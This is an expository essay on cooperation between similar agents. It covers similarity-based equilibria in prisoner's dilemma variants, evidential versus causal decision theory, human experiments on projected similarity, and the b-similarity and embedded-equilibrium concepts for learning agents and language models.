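Daring and swerving both count as cooperating. Let the score be 0 if neither policy ever defects at a score of 0, and 1 otherwise. This sensibly measures whether two agents are alike in their willingness to cooperate. Suppose Alice and Bob both defect at a score of 1, but at a score of 0 Alice dares and Bob swerves. The score is then 0, so Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 1.

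Bob cannot improve on this. If he copies Alice, both agents dare and he gets 0. If his agent defects, hers sees a score of 1 and defects too, and he again gets 0. The same pair with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, with payoffs of 1 and 3, and neither equilibrium is better for both principals. The signal determines whether the agents cooperate, but not which one gives way. The payoffs are not additive, since switching from daring to swerving gains 1 against a daring opponent and loses 2 against a swerving one.

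There is also an equal equilibrium, in which both agents dare two thirds of the time and swerve otherwise. It gives each principal only 1, so Alice prefers the unequal equilibrium and Bob is indifferent. If both agents could observe a coin flip as well as the score, two identical policies could use the coin to determine who dares, and each principal could expect 2. Levine and Pesendorfer mention using a coin to assign roles in their model of players who recognise their own strategy.

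### A score that one side sees less reliably

Unequal payoffs can also arise in the plain dilemma if one agent observes the score less accurately than the other. In another of Oesterheld and colleagues' counterexamples, both agents see 1 when the policies differ. When the policies are identical, Alice's agent always sees 0, while Bob's agent usually sees 0 but has a small probability of seeing a number just below 1.

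Let that probability be 10%, let the number be 0.9 and let G = 2. Both principals submit the same policy, which cooperates at scores up to 1/2. Alice's agent always cooperates, while Bob's agent defects in the 10% of cases where it gets a false alarm. On average, Alice receives 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and Bob receives 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. A principal who switched to any other policy would earn at most 1, because the other agent would defect, so neither principal switches.

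The principal with the poorer information earns more. Alice can't do the same as Bob, because her agent never gets a false alarm that would excuse defecting. If both principals submitted a cut-off of 0.95 instead, Bob's agent would cooperate despite the false alarms and each would get 2. That is also an equilibrium, and Alice prefers it, but Bob prefers the first one. This condition may be hard to meet for real agents, since two companies that inspect each other's systems will rarely have equally good tools or equal access.

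### What is unique

The uniqueness claim covers the payoffs but not the equilibrium or the policies. If the two principals receive equal payoffs in each of two equilibria, and one equilibrium gives them both more than the other, it dominates the other. So all undominated equilibria under a given score must have the same payoffs.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and so do the lower shared cut-offs in the uniform-noise example. Even if both principals want full cooperation, they may have to coordinate on the same policy. Suppose the score is 0 for identical policies and 1 for all others. Policies with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 then behave the same way, cooperating at a score of 0 and defecting at 1. The agents cooperate fully if both principals choose the same cut-off, but if one chooses 0.3 and the other 0.7, the score is 1 and both agents defect.

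The theorem also doesn't guarantee much cooperation. A constant score satisfies all three conditions on the score, but the best equilibrium it allows in the dilemma is mutual defection, with equal payoffs of 1. The best payoff depends on the score, as the results on normal noise showed. A best equilibrium may not exist at all. If the principals in the uniform-noise example had to choose cut-offs strictly below 1, a slightly higher shared cut-off would always be better. Oesterheld mentioned a technical caveat of this sort to Filan, though both thought it reasonable to assume that an undominated equilibrium exists.

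Principals would not necessarily find the best equilibrium. In Levine and Pesendorfer's model, imitation leads to it if recognition is perfect. A strategy prevails in the long run in this model if, in a population containing only it and one rival, it earns more than the rival whenever it makes up at least half of the population, and this holds for every rival. The strategy that meets this condition gets the best equal outcome against copies of itself, and against other strategies it plays an action that never earns it less than its opponent. The model partly builds in this equality, because all the players come from one population and copy one another. When recognition is imperfect, the long-run outcome can be worse than the equilibrium of the base game.

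Filan thought the uniqueness theorem's requirements for the score were relatively weak, while Oesterheld described the conditions on the game and the score together as "quite strong". Both descriptions seem fair, since we would expect a measure of likeness to rank copies as most alike, but few real interactions are perfectly symmetric. For example, one of the two charitable funds might have $15,000 to give instead of $10,000. If both gave to the climate, each would get 50,000 units. If both cleaned their own streets, the richer fund would get 45,000 and the poorer one 30,000. The richer fund would then gain 5,000 units from cooperation and the poorer one 20,000, and the theorem does not determine how often each would cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues list more general results of this kind as an open problem.

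## Two reasons to cooperate with a similar agent: correlation and signal

In the theorems about difference games, principals choose policies before anyone compares them. They have a *signal reason* to cooperate, since a less cooperative policy changes the score the other side sees and so makes it cooperate less. An agent already in the dilemma, facing a copy of itself, has another reason to cooperate, because the copy will probably do the same. This is the *correlation reason*, that an agent's cooperation is evidence that a similar agent will cooperate.

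The two arguments rest on different assumptions, and in some situations only one of them works. They are easy to confuse because both recommend cooperating with similar agents.

### The dilemma against a copy

Suppose two agents run the same policy in the one-shot dilemma. They choose at the same time, and each knows the other is a copy. The case for cooperating, as Conitzer and Oesterheld describe it, has three premises.

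1. If the agent cooperates, its copy will probably cooperate, and if it defects, its copy will probably defect.
2. The agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
3. The agent should choose the action with the best expected outcome, treating its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do.

Suppose G = 2 and the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its copy's choice will match its own, whichever choice it makes. If it cooperates, it can expect 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If it defects, it can expect 2 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.2. By the third premise, it should cooperate.

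Douglas Hofstadter (1983) used the term *superrationality* for a version of the argument that requires the players to be equally rational, but not copies of each other. If they all know they are equally rational, they can expect to reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is best when everyone picks it. The correlation here comes from the players' reasoning, and it is weaker if they reason differently.

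The dilemma against a copy closely resembles *Newcomb's problem*, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking it alone. But people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

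Steven Brams (1975) and David Lewis (1979) pointed out that the prisoner's dilemma resembles Newcomb's problem. Here, the copy's choice takes the place of the prediction. Defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff, just as taking the transparent box adds $1,000. The other player's cooperation adds G, just as a full opaque box adds $1,000,000. If one unit is worth $1,000 and G is 1,000, one player's payoffs are exactly those in Newcomb's problem.

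### Evidential, causal and functional decision theory

An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given that it takes that action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this as choosing the action that would be the best news about oneself. An evidential reasoner accepts all three premises and cooperates with its copy.

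Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges its actions only by what they would cause. A causal reasoner can accept the first two premises but rejects the third, because its choice has no effect on the copy's. Defecting is therefore better by 1 no matter how likely the copy is to cooperate, as in the ordinary dilemma.

Economists have described the same contrast in terms of beliefs. In *Evidential Equilibria* (2015), al-Nowaihi and Dhami give each player a function that maps each strategy the player might choose to what the player expects others to do. This expectation is the same for every strategy if the player reasons causally, but may vary if the player reasons evidentially. In the simplest evidential case, a player who would cooperate with probability p expects the other player to do the same. The player's expected payoff is Gp + 1 − p, or 1 + (G − 1)p, which is highest when p =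 1.

This version also covers copies that randomise. Two copies that each flip their own coin may act differently, and how one coin lands is no evidence about how the other lands. But the copies share the same probability of cooperating, so each agent's choice is evidence about that probability.

Evidential theorists can point out that two evidential copies get G each, while two causal copies get only 1 each. Causal theorists reply that this comparison is unfair because the evidential agent was lucky to face a cooperator. With G = 2, that agent got 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting, whereas the causal agent faced a defector and got 1, the most it could get.

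Treating one's action as evidence also seems to give bad advice in some cases. Suppose a gene makes people like chewing gum and also gives them a disease, but the gum itself is harmless. Deciding to chew gum may be evidence of having the gene, but avoiding gum does nothing to prevent the disease. Evidential theorists can reply that a person who notices a craving for gum already has evidence of the gene, and chewing may add nothing to it.

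*Functional decision theory*, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend, is a third view. An agent that follows it asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, wherever that procedure runs. A copy runs the same procedure, so the agent cooperates with it. The gene does not run the procedure, so the agent chews the gum. This theory replaces the third premise and needs a stronger version of the first. An evidential reasoner can count a mere tendency to act alike as evidence, but a functional reasoner needs the other agent's choice to depend on the same computation. It is unclear how to judge this when two agents are similar but not identical.

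Meulemans and colleagues give a reason to expect such correlations. In the usual model of a learning agent, the agent has beliefs about its environment but treats its own policy as separate. Their agents instead have beliefs about a whole "universe" that includes themselves, so they predict their own actions too. If such an agent gives some weight to the hypothesis that it and its partner run the same policy, learning that it is about to cooperate makes it expect more cooperation from its partner.

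Meulemans and colleagues also prove that this correlation arises when an agent starts out favouring simple hypotheses. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent considers it more likely. They take this as support for evidential reasoning and define equilibrium concepts based on it. The result strongly supports the first premise. But a causal theorist could accept these predictions and still deny that an agent should choose an action because of what it indicates about others.

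### A reason that works through the score

The signal reason has different premises. Suppose that Alice is deciding whether to submit a less cooperative policy in the difference game.

1. Her choice of policy affects the score that Bob's agent sees.
2. Bob's policy cooperates less at the scores that a less cooperative policy would produce.
3. She would lose more from his agent's defections than she would gain from her own agent's.

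In the central example with G = 3, for instance, lowering her cut-off from 1 to 0.8 gains Alice 0.4 and costs her 0.6.

Alice's policy affects the score, which affects what Bob's agent does, which affects her payoff. Each step is an ordinary cause, so a causal reasoner can accept the whole argument. The argument takes Bob's policy as given, so it doesn't depend on whether Alice's choice is also evidence about his. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld described the result as a pressure to become a copy of an opponent who cooperates only with similar agents.

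The signal reason applies only if Bob has submitted a policy that rewards similarity. The correlation reason doesn't require this, because a copy's choice can match without the copy reacting to anything.

The two reasons are easy to confuse even in simple cases. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami describe a tournament that Howard (1988) ran between five copies of a program that always defected and five copies of one called MIRROR, which cooperated only if it recognised its opponent as another MIRROR. The MIRROR programs scored higher than the defectors. If every program meets every other once and G = 2, each MIRROR gets 2 from each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13, while each defector gets 9.

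Al-Nowaihi and Dhami consider Howard's argument for programs like MIRROR identical in spirit to evidential reasoning. But MIRROR does well because it can recognise its opponent. Anyone who replaced one of the copies with a defector would lose the others' cooperation, which a causal reasoner would want to avoid. This is the signal reason to cooperate, except that the program recognises its opponent instead of reading a similarity score.

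### Four cases that separate them

When copies see no signal, only the correlation reason applies. An evidential agent that knows it faces a copy cooperates, and a causal agent defects. If Alice and Bob each submit a policy for their own agent, neither has a signal reason to submit a cooperative one, because each could make their agent defect without affecting what the other's agent does. But if one company ran both agents and had to give them the same policy, its choice would cause both actions, so even a causal reasoner would have them cooperate.

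Dissimilar agents may be wrongly told that they are alike. An evidential agent that believes this message will cooperate, because the correlation reason depends on what the agent believes. If its partner defects, the agent gets 0. Once the agent learns that the message is false, it no longer has this reason to cooperate.

Whether Alice has the signal reason to cooperate depends on the kind of error in the score. If the score is 0 for every pair of policies, she has no signal reason, because Bob's agent can't detect a switch to defection. But a score might also be low because it leaves out most of the differences between the agents while still reflecting the one that matters. Filan asked about two agents that would both cooperate with a willing partner but would react differently if cooperation broke down. Oesterheld thought a score that depended only on how they treat similar agents would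 be enough for a cooperative equilibrium. Such a score could be 0 for agents that differ in almost every other way. It would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of overall likeness, but Alice would still have a reason not to submit a defecting policy, because that would raise the score.

**Agents that see the signal and may then change their policies.** Suppose both agents have seen a score of 0. If Alice's agent now switches to defection, the score Bob's agent saw stays the same, so the signal reason no longer applies. With G = 2, the switch earns her 3 instead of 2. Bob's agent is in the same position. If both principals foresee this, neither can count on the score. The result that Duclaux and colleagues proved for changes the opponent can't detect then applies, and in the dilemma that result is mutual defection.

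The score can still support cooperation if it reflects how each agent would revise its policy. If an agent would reconsider and defect after seeing a low score, its policy is in effect to defect at low scores, and the comparison should use that policy.

The correlation reason can still apply when the agents can revise their choices after seeing the score. If they are still copies at that point, each can treat its own decision to keep cooperating as evidence that the other will do the same. This reasoning fails if only one of them can revise, because they no longer face the same decision.

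**Principals that choose once and cannot revise.** These principals are playing the difference game, and the signal reason applies in full. The correlation reason may also apply, but between the principals. If Alice and Bob reason alike, her choice of policy is evidence about his. If Alice reasons evidentially and is confident enough of this, she might submit a policy that cooperates at every score because she expects Bob to do so too. The signal reason could not justify that choice, because if Bob's agent cooperates at every score, Alice does better by defecting.

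Correlation between the principals could also help them escape mutual defection. If Bob's policy always defects and Alice reasons causally, she gains nothing by submitting a cooperative cut-off. If she reasons evidentially, she might submit one anyway if she thought her choice was good evidence that Bob would too.

### Does the principal's choice answer the agent's question?

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues write that the principals' viewpoint avoids the philosophical issues that arise for the agent. One could object that this leaves those issues unresolved. Conitzer and Oesterheld themselves say that the study of program equilibria "sidesteps" how the agent should learn or reason, since it assumes only that the designers are rational.

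If agents can revise their policies, a causal reasoner would submit a cooperative policy and then want to abandon it once the scores were out. So showing that a policy is the best one to submit does not show that an agent running it has good reason to follow it. Meulemans and colleagues mention that the philosopher Arif Ahmed has used this kind of inconsistency over time to argue against causal decision theory.

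One reply is that we are in the principals' position, because people who build an agent choose how it will act. An agent with a threshold policy acts on the number it observes, so it doesn't need to settle whether its own action is evidence of what the other agent will do. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that the outside view may be appropriate for this reason.

A stronger reply would connect the principal's viewpoint with the agent's. Oesterheld and colleagues point to similar changes of perspective in work on Newcomb's problem, including Gauthier (1989) and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022). Gauthier's general position was that if it is rational to adopt a plan, it can be rational to carry it out, even when a different act would have a better result at the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer studied when an agent that reasons from inside a situation will choose what looked best beforehand. If Gauthier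 is right, the principal's answer is also the agent's. But a causal theorist can reject the inference from a rational plan to a rational act. If someone will reward you for being disposed to act irrationally, it may be rational to acquire the disposition, but that doesn't make the act rational.

The reply therefore works for simple agents whose policies people specify completely. It is less satisfying for agents that must work out for themselves what to do in situations their designers did not foresee. For this reason, Conitzer and Oesterheld think a theory of the agent's own reasoning would be useful in practice, and they would like to see learning systems that discover cooperative policies by themselves. They also say philosophers have given little guidance on how to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory. Some existing learning methods produce behaviour closer to causal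 reasoning, and others to evidential reasoning. Which theory a language model's choices fit is an empirical question.

A principal might have a signal reason to submit an agent that uses the correlation reason. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a program by Critch and co-authors that cooperates if its own cooperation implies that the opponent cooperates, a test that resembles the first premise of the correlation reason. A principal could submit this program for purely causal reasons, because other programs can detect that it runs this test.

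### What people do

People cooperate in one-shot dilemmas far more often than causal reasoning and self-interest predict. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami report that about half of the players cooperate in typical experiments. They suggest that many of these players use evidential reasoning, though they regard it as a useful heuristic and not a valid form of inference.

In *Methodological individualism in experimental games* (2008), the psychologist Joachim Krueger argues that players who know nothing else about their partners can rationally use their own choice as a clue to what their partners will choose, since most people by definition choose what the majority chooses. People do this much more for members of their own group than for outsiders. Jon Elster had called such thinking magical, a case where "the tail believes it can wag the dog". Krueger answers that players can reason this way without believing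 that they influence anyone.

There is some evidence that people's beliefs follow this pattern. According to al-Nowaihi and Dhami, both cooperators and defectors think there is a 60 to 70% chance that others will choose as they do. In *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Krueger and Acevedo (2007) found that players who project their own attitudes onto others are more likely to cooperate.

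However, these beliefs are too weak to justify much cooperation. If the chance of a match is 65% and G = 2, a cooperator can expect 1.3 and a defector 1.7, so even an evidential reasoner should defect. The belief figures also come from different people, so they do not show what a cooperator would have believed after deciding to defect. The direction of influence is unclear too, since some people may cooperate because they expect others to.

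*Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Acevedo and Krueger, 2005) studied this kind of reasoning. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami interpret the results as showing that people apply it to human partners but not to non-human ones. A pure evidential reasoner would treat a person and a machine the same if both were equally likely to match its choice. How people treat one another may therefore be a poor guide to how they would treat a similar machine.

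The evidence is also mixed. Berger (2018), in *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, tested a formal version of the idea in a different one-shot game and found no sign that players projected their choices onto others.

*Causality in Solving Economic Problems* (Robinson, Sloman and colleagues, 2010) reports the experiment that comes closest to separating correlation from causal influence. The researchers gave 116 students six imaginary business problems and excluded five students from the analysis. In one, the student worked for the Bank of Japan and had to buy either dollars or euros. If both the student and a competitor bought dollars, each would earn $1 billion. If both bought euros, each would earn $100 million. If only one bought euros, that side would earn $1.2 billion and the other $50 million. Buying euros was therefore equivalent to defecting.

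The researchers told the students that the competitor's choices had matched theirs 90% of the time. An evidential reasoner who expected this to continue would predict an average of $905 million from buying dollars and $210 million from buying euros. The researchers varied the explanation for the match. In some problems, both sides had chosen independently using the same information, such as economic data. In others, the competitor had waited for the student's choice and then responded to it. In the rest, the researchers gave no explanation.

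Students defected in 64% of choices when both sides had chosen independently, 51% when the competitor responded to the student, and 66% when there was no explanation. So most choices went against the evidential recommendation, even though the expected payoff from cooperating was more than four times as high. A causal link increased cooperation, but 36% of choices were cooperative even without one. It is hard to tell how many of these were due to the correlation, because the experiment had no comparison in which the competitor matched the student less often. The students were also not playing for real money.

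Robinson and colleagues also looked at the reasons the students wrote in the two problems that came without an explanation. Students whose reasons implied that they could influence the competitor defected 12% of the time in one problem and 4% in the other. Those who attributed the match to a shared cause defected 94% and 82% of the time. These results don't fit well with Krueger's view that people can cooperate because of correlation without believing in influence. But the students wrote their reasons after choosing, so some may have mentioned influence only to justify their choice.

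## What a given degree of similarity means and how much is enough

An agent that reasons evidentially has a clear reason to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. But most agents it meets will be only somewhat similar, and a figure such as "60% similar" is not enough to predict what they will do. With G = 2, an evidential reasoner should cooperate under one natural interpretation of this figure and defect under another.

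Whether Alice should cooperate depends on how much she can infer about Bob's choice from her own. Suppose she thinks Bob will cooperate with probability c if she cooperates and with probability d if she defects. She can expect Gc from cooperating and Gd + 1 from defecting, so cooperating is better if c − d is greater than 1/G. With G = 2, Bob's probability of cooperating must be more than 50 percentage points higher if she cooperates than if she defects.

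### Copying and matching

"60% similar" might mean that Bob copies any change in Alice's behaviour with probability 60% and otherwise does what he would have done anyway. If he was going to defect, he cooperates 60% of the time if she cooperates and never if she defects. If he was going to cooperate, he always cooperates if she does and cooperates 40% of the time if she defects. In both cases, her cooperation makes his 60 percentage points more likely, which is enough for her to cooperate when G = 2. In general, if Bob copies with probability b, Alice should cooperate when b is greater than 1/G.

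The figure might instead mean that Bob's action has a 60% chance of matching Alice's. He then cooperates 60% of the time if she cooperates and 40% of the time if she defects. The difference is 20 points, so she should defect. If the probability of a match is p, the difference is 2p − 1, which exceeds 1/G when p exceeds (G + 1)/(2G).

| G | Copying probability needed | Matching probability needed |
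|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |

A matching probability of 0% means that Bob is certain to do the opposite of what Alice does. A copying probability of 0% means that their choices are unrelated, which corresponds to a matching probability of 50%. A copying probability of 60% therefore gives Alice as much reason to cooperate as a matching probability of 80%.

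When Kundu and colleagues told language models only that they were some percentage similar to their opponent, the models interpreted the statement in several incompatible ways. The models still disagreed after the researchers specified that the percentage described how alike the two agents' reasoning was. Most of those that calculated a payoff assumed that an opponent who didn't copy them would choose independently, while a few assumed it would choose the opposite action.

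A record of how often two agents have agreed may fit neither interpretation. Suppose two unrelated agents each defect 95% of the time. Their actions match in about 90% of games, but knowing one agent's choice doesn't help predict the other's, so neither has a reason to cooperate.

### Fischer's theory of expected similarity

The matching interpretation is central to subjective expected relative similarity, a theory of human cooperation that Fischer proposed in 2009. According to *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas* (2015), the theory predicts that people are more likely to cooperate when they think their partner will probably make the same choice, and when the game has a low *similarity threshold*. This threshold is the matching probability above which cooperating has the higher expected payoff. In the dilemma used here, it is (G + 1)/(2G).

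The theory also applies to other games. *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* considers 78 types of game in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In 57 of them, the best choice for at least one player depends on how likely the players are to choose alike.

In an experiment in the same paper, pairs of strangers met briefly and then played one-shot games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 73.6% of choices were cooperative when the threshold was 61% (a G of about 4.5), compared with 43.5% when it was 83% (a G of about 1.5). In chicken, cooperation also fell, from 95.2% at the lowest threshold to 54.7% at the highest. In the battle of the sexes, where two people want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, it fell from 80% to 41.9%.

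These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that people reason this way. A lower threshold in the dilemma means that cooperation is worth more relative to what the cooperator gives up, and many other theories also predict that people then cooperate more. Perceived similarity also helped predict choices, but the researchers did not manipulate it, and someone who already intends to cooperate may be more inclined to see a partner as similar.

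The theory also leaves some cooperation unexplained. If the participants expected a match with the 60 to 70% probability typical of other experiments, many would have been near or above the 61% threshold, but most would have been well below the 83% threshold. Yet more than 40% of choices at the higher threshold were cooperative.

### The b-similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues built the copying interpretation into an equilibrium concept for symmetric games. Suppose all players use the same strategy s. This is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if no player gains by switching to another strategy s′, assuming that each other player makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps to s. For two players, the condition is

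u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s) for every s′,

where u is a player's expected payoff, with the player's own strategy listed first.

In the dilemma, suppose both players cooperate with probability x and Alice considers changing hers to y. She expects Bob to cooperate with probability (1 − b)x + by, so her expected payoff is

1 + G(1 − b)x + (Gb − 1)y.

Only the last term depends on y. If b is greater than 1/G, she gains by raising y until she always cooperates, so full cooperation is the only equilibrium. If b is less than 1/G, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. If b equals 1/G, she is indifferent, and any shared probability of cooperating is an equilibrium.

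This is a stronger result than any for the difference game, where mutual defection is always an equilibrium. Here, Alice treats her own switch from defection to cooperation as evidence that Bob will switch too. With G = 2 and b = 0.6, she expects 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so mutual defection is unstable.

The switch from defection to cooperation is this abrupt only because the payoffs are additive. In the non-additive dilemma from earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Under Kundu and colleagues' formula, both players always defect up to b = 1/4. Above that, they cooperate more often as b rises, two thirds of the time at b = 1/2 and every time at b = 2/3.

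### From strangers to exact copies

When b = 0, nobody else joins a deviation, so a b-similarity equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. When b = 1, everyone joins, so the players must use the strategy that is best for them when they all use it. In the dilemma, that strategy is full cooperation for every G above 1. Kundu and colleagues compare this case to John Roemer's *Kantian equilibrium*, in which players ask whether they would want everyone to make the same change.

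For values of b in between, Kundu and colleagues proved that each player's equilibrium payoff in a two-player game is at most R(1 − b) below the payoff from the best shared strategy, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. They proved this by considering a player who switches to the best shared strategy. With probability b the other player switches too and both get the best shared payoff. Otherwise, the first player gets at most R less than that. The expected payoff from switching is therefore at most R(1 − b) below the best shared payoff, and the equilibrium payoff must be at least as high as the payoff from switching, because switching can't be profitable in equilibrium.

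With G = 2, R is 3, so at b = 0.9 each player gets at least 1.7. In fact each gets 2, because b is well above the threshold. The bound is more useful for games whose equilibria are hard to calculate.

Similarity can also help players choose between equilibria. In the stag hunt, two people who hunt a stag together get 5 each, anyone who hunts a hare gets 3, and anyone who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. But if a hare hunter switches to stag and the other player switches too with probability b, the first expects 5b. This is more than 3 when b is above 0.6, so only the stag equilibrium remains.

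In chicken, the effect is gradual. In Kundu and colleagues' version, each driver loses 10 in a crash and gets 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, the driver who goes straight gains 1 and the other loses 1. Each driver goes straight 10% of the time when b = 0, about 3% when b = 0.5 and about 0.5% when b = 0.9. They swerve every time only if b = 1. For any lower b, a driver who expects the other to swerve can gain by going straight very occasionally, because the chance that both do so at once is tiny.

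### More than two players

A player in a larger group must consider how many of the others will follow. If b = 0.5 and there are two other players, there is a 25% chance that both will. The bound on losses therefore weakens quickly as the group grows. At b = 0.9, players may lose up to 10% of the payoff range in a two-player game, but up to 61% in a ten-player game.

How much this matters depends on whether partial cooperation is useful. In a *public goods game*, each player has one unit to keep or contribute, and the contributions are multiplied and shared equally among all players. Each contribution helps the group even if others keep their units. If the multiplier is 1.5, full contribution is the only equilibrium when b is above 33% for two players, 50% for three and 63% for ten. The threshold rises with group size because contributors get back less of their own unit, 0.75 with two players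 and 0.15 with ten, but a b of 67% is enough for a group of any size.

These figures assume that all players are equally similar. Suppose that Alice and Bob copy each other with probability 0.9, but that the probability is only 0.2 between Carol and each of them. In the three-player game, contributing is worthwhile for a player whose copying probabilities with the other two add up to more than 1. Alice and Bob each have a total of 1.1, so they should contribute, but Carol has only 0.4, so she should not. This game has no b-similarity equilibrium, because the definition requires everyone to use the same strategy. The concept is therefore a poor fit for groups in which only some members have reason to cooperate.

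### Games without an equilibrium

A b-similarity equilibrium may not exist, even in two-player games. Kundu and colleagues give an example like rock, paper, scissors, in which the winner gets 2, the loser gets −2 and both players get 1 for a tie. If b = 0, each player chooses each action a third of the time in equilibrium. If b = 1, any single action is an equilibrium, because the players always tie.

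There is no equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. If both players always choose rock, each gets 1. A player who switches to paper wins if the other stays with rock and ties if the other also switches, for an expected payoff of 2 − b, which is more than 1. If both players instead randomise equally, each gets an average of 1/3. A player who switches to always choosing rock still expects 1/3 if the other keeps randomising, but gets 1 if the other also switches. Kundu and colleagues proved that every other way of randomising is unstable too.

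Games that are closer to economic competition can also lack an equilibrium. In one version of the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2. At b = 0.45, if both sellers charge 2, each can raise its expected payoff from 2 to 2.25 by moving to 5. But if both charge 5, each can raise its expected payoff from 5 to 5.1 by moving to 4. The game has no equilibrium when b is between 0.4 and 0.5. Symmetric games with two players and two actions always have an equilibrium, as long as the players agree on how similar they are.

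### Agents that infer how similar they are

In the models so far, the players start with a figure for their similarity. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study, called *embedded Bayesian agents*, have to infer it. Such an agent assigns a probability to each of a set of possible universes, each of which includes the agent's own policy. It updates these probabilities after its own actions as well as its observations. When it considers an action, it works out which universes that action would make more likely and what the other agents do in them. It then chooses the action with the best expected result.

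Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by *mutual information*, which is how much an agent could learn about the rest of the universe from knowing its own policy. Suppose the only policies are always cooperating and always defecting, and each is equally likely. Alice is 60% confident that Bob's policy is a copy of hers, and otherwise considers it independent. She therefore expects their actions to match 80% of the time. The mutual information is about 0.28 bits, on a scale from 0 for unrelated policies to 1 for certain copies. The 60%, the 80% and the 0.28 bits all describe the same belief.

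Mutual information would also be 1 bit if Alice were certain that Bob had the opposite policy. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers connections of any kind, although they focus on those due to similarity. An agent therefore can't tell whether it should cooperate from the number of bits alone.

One example shows how agents can come to recognise their similarity. Two identical agents play the dilemma repeatedly with G = 2, each considering only the current round's payoff. Neither knows whether the other is a copy or has an independently chosen policy. Cooperating becomes worthwhile once an agent is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy, the same 1/G threshold as before.

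Suppose two agents are copies of each other, but each starts out only 10% confident of this. Both defect at first. Their actions match in every round, and each match makes them more confident, since an independent policy might have cooperated instead. They switch permanently to cooperation once they think that fewer than one in nine independent policies would have defected for so long. If they think that at least one in nine would defect forever against a defector, they never become confident enough to cooperate. Whether two identical agents end up cooperating can thus depend on their initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should start out highly confident that they are copies, because this follows from favouring simple hypotheses.

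### Where such agents end up

Meulemans and colleagues use two equilibrium concepts to describe how these agents behave in the long run. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions indicate, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also know one another's policies and agree on how those policies depend on each other. Mutual cooperation in the one-shot dilemma can be an equilibrium of both kinds, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

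These concepts build on Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibria*, in which the players' actions may be correlated and each player takes an action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that, in an infinitely repeated game, their agents eventually come as close as desired to a subjective embedded equilibrium if they can see one another's actions and know their own payoffs. If all the agents start with the same beliefs, their behaviour also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

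The theorem assumes that each agent gives the true universe a positive probability from the start, which researchers call a *grain of truth*. This is hard to guarantee because the true universe contains the other agents' policies, and those policies depend on what the other agents believe. If Alice adds Bob's policy to her set of possibilities, her own best policy may change. Bob must then add her new policy to his set, which may change his own best policy. Meulemans and colleagues construct agents that avoid this loop, but these agents consider every computable universe, which no real computer could do. The theorem therefore applies to perfect reasoners, and it is unclear how closely real learning systems approach them.

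Even perfect reasoners can keep false beliefs about actions they never take. If Alice and Bob always cooperate, Alice never tests her belief that Bob would defect if she did. The problem is worse when agents don't know how their actions affect their rewards. An agent might believe that any change to its policy would be disastrous, and so never try one. Meulemans and colleagues proved that in this more general setting, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. The concept therefore rules out very little unless we limit what the agents may believe. The same is true of the corresponding concept for agents that reason causally.

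### The causal theorist's objection

A causal theorist would reject how all these theories evaluate a deviation. Suppose Alice and Bob both cooperate, with G = 2 and b = 0.9. According to the b-similarity equilibrium, Alice can expect only 1.2 from defecting, because Bob will probably defect too. The causal theorist replies that Alice's defection can't change what Bob does, so if he is going to cooperate, she gets 3 by defecting, however high b is.

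The same objection applies to Fischer's matching probability and to dependency and embedded equilibria. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that falsely believes its own action causes its opponent's, and that learns to cooperate under the same conditions as their embedded agent. A causal theorist could say that the embedded agent acts as if it had the same false belief. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly because it makes more cooperation possible, which would not persuade someone who thinks this cooperation is irrational. Their other, practical reason is that current AI models learn which events tend to occur together, and it is not easy to make them predict the effects of an intervention instead.

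Kundu and colleagues offer their concept mainly as a description of how language models decide, and do not try to settle the dispute. They accept that a causal reasoner would defect at any level of similarity. This objection matters less for a theory that only describes behaviour, since people or models may reason evidentially whether or not they should.

The objection does not apply when Alice's change actually affects what Bob does. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass (2018) studied *translucent players*, who believe that others may detect a change of plan and respond to it. If the players are right, even a causal reasoner should take that response into account.

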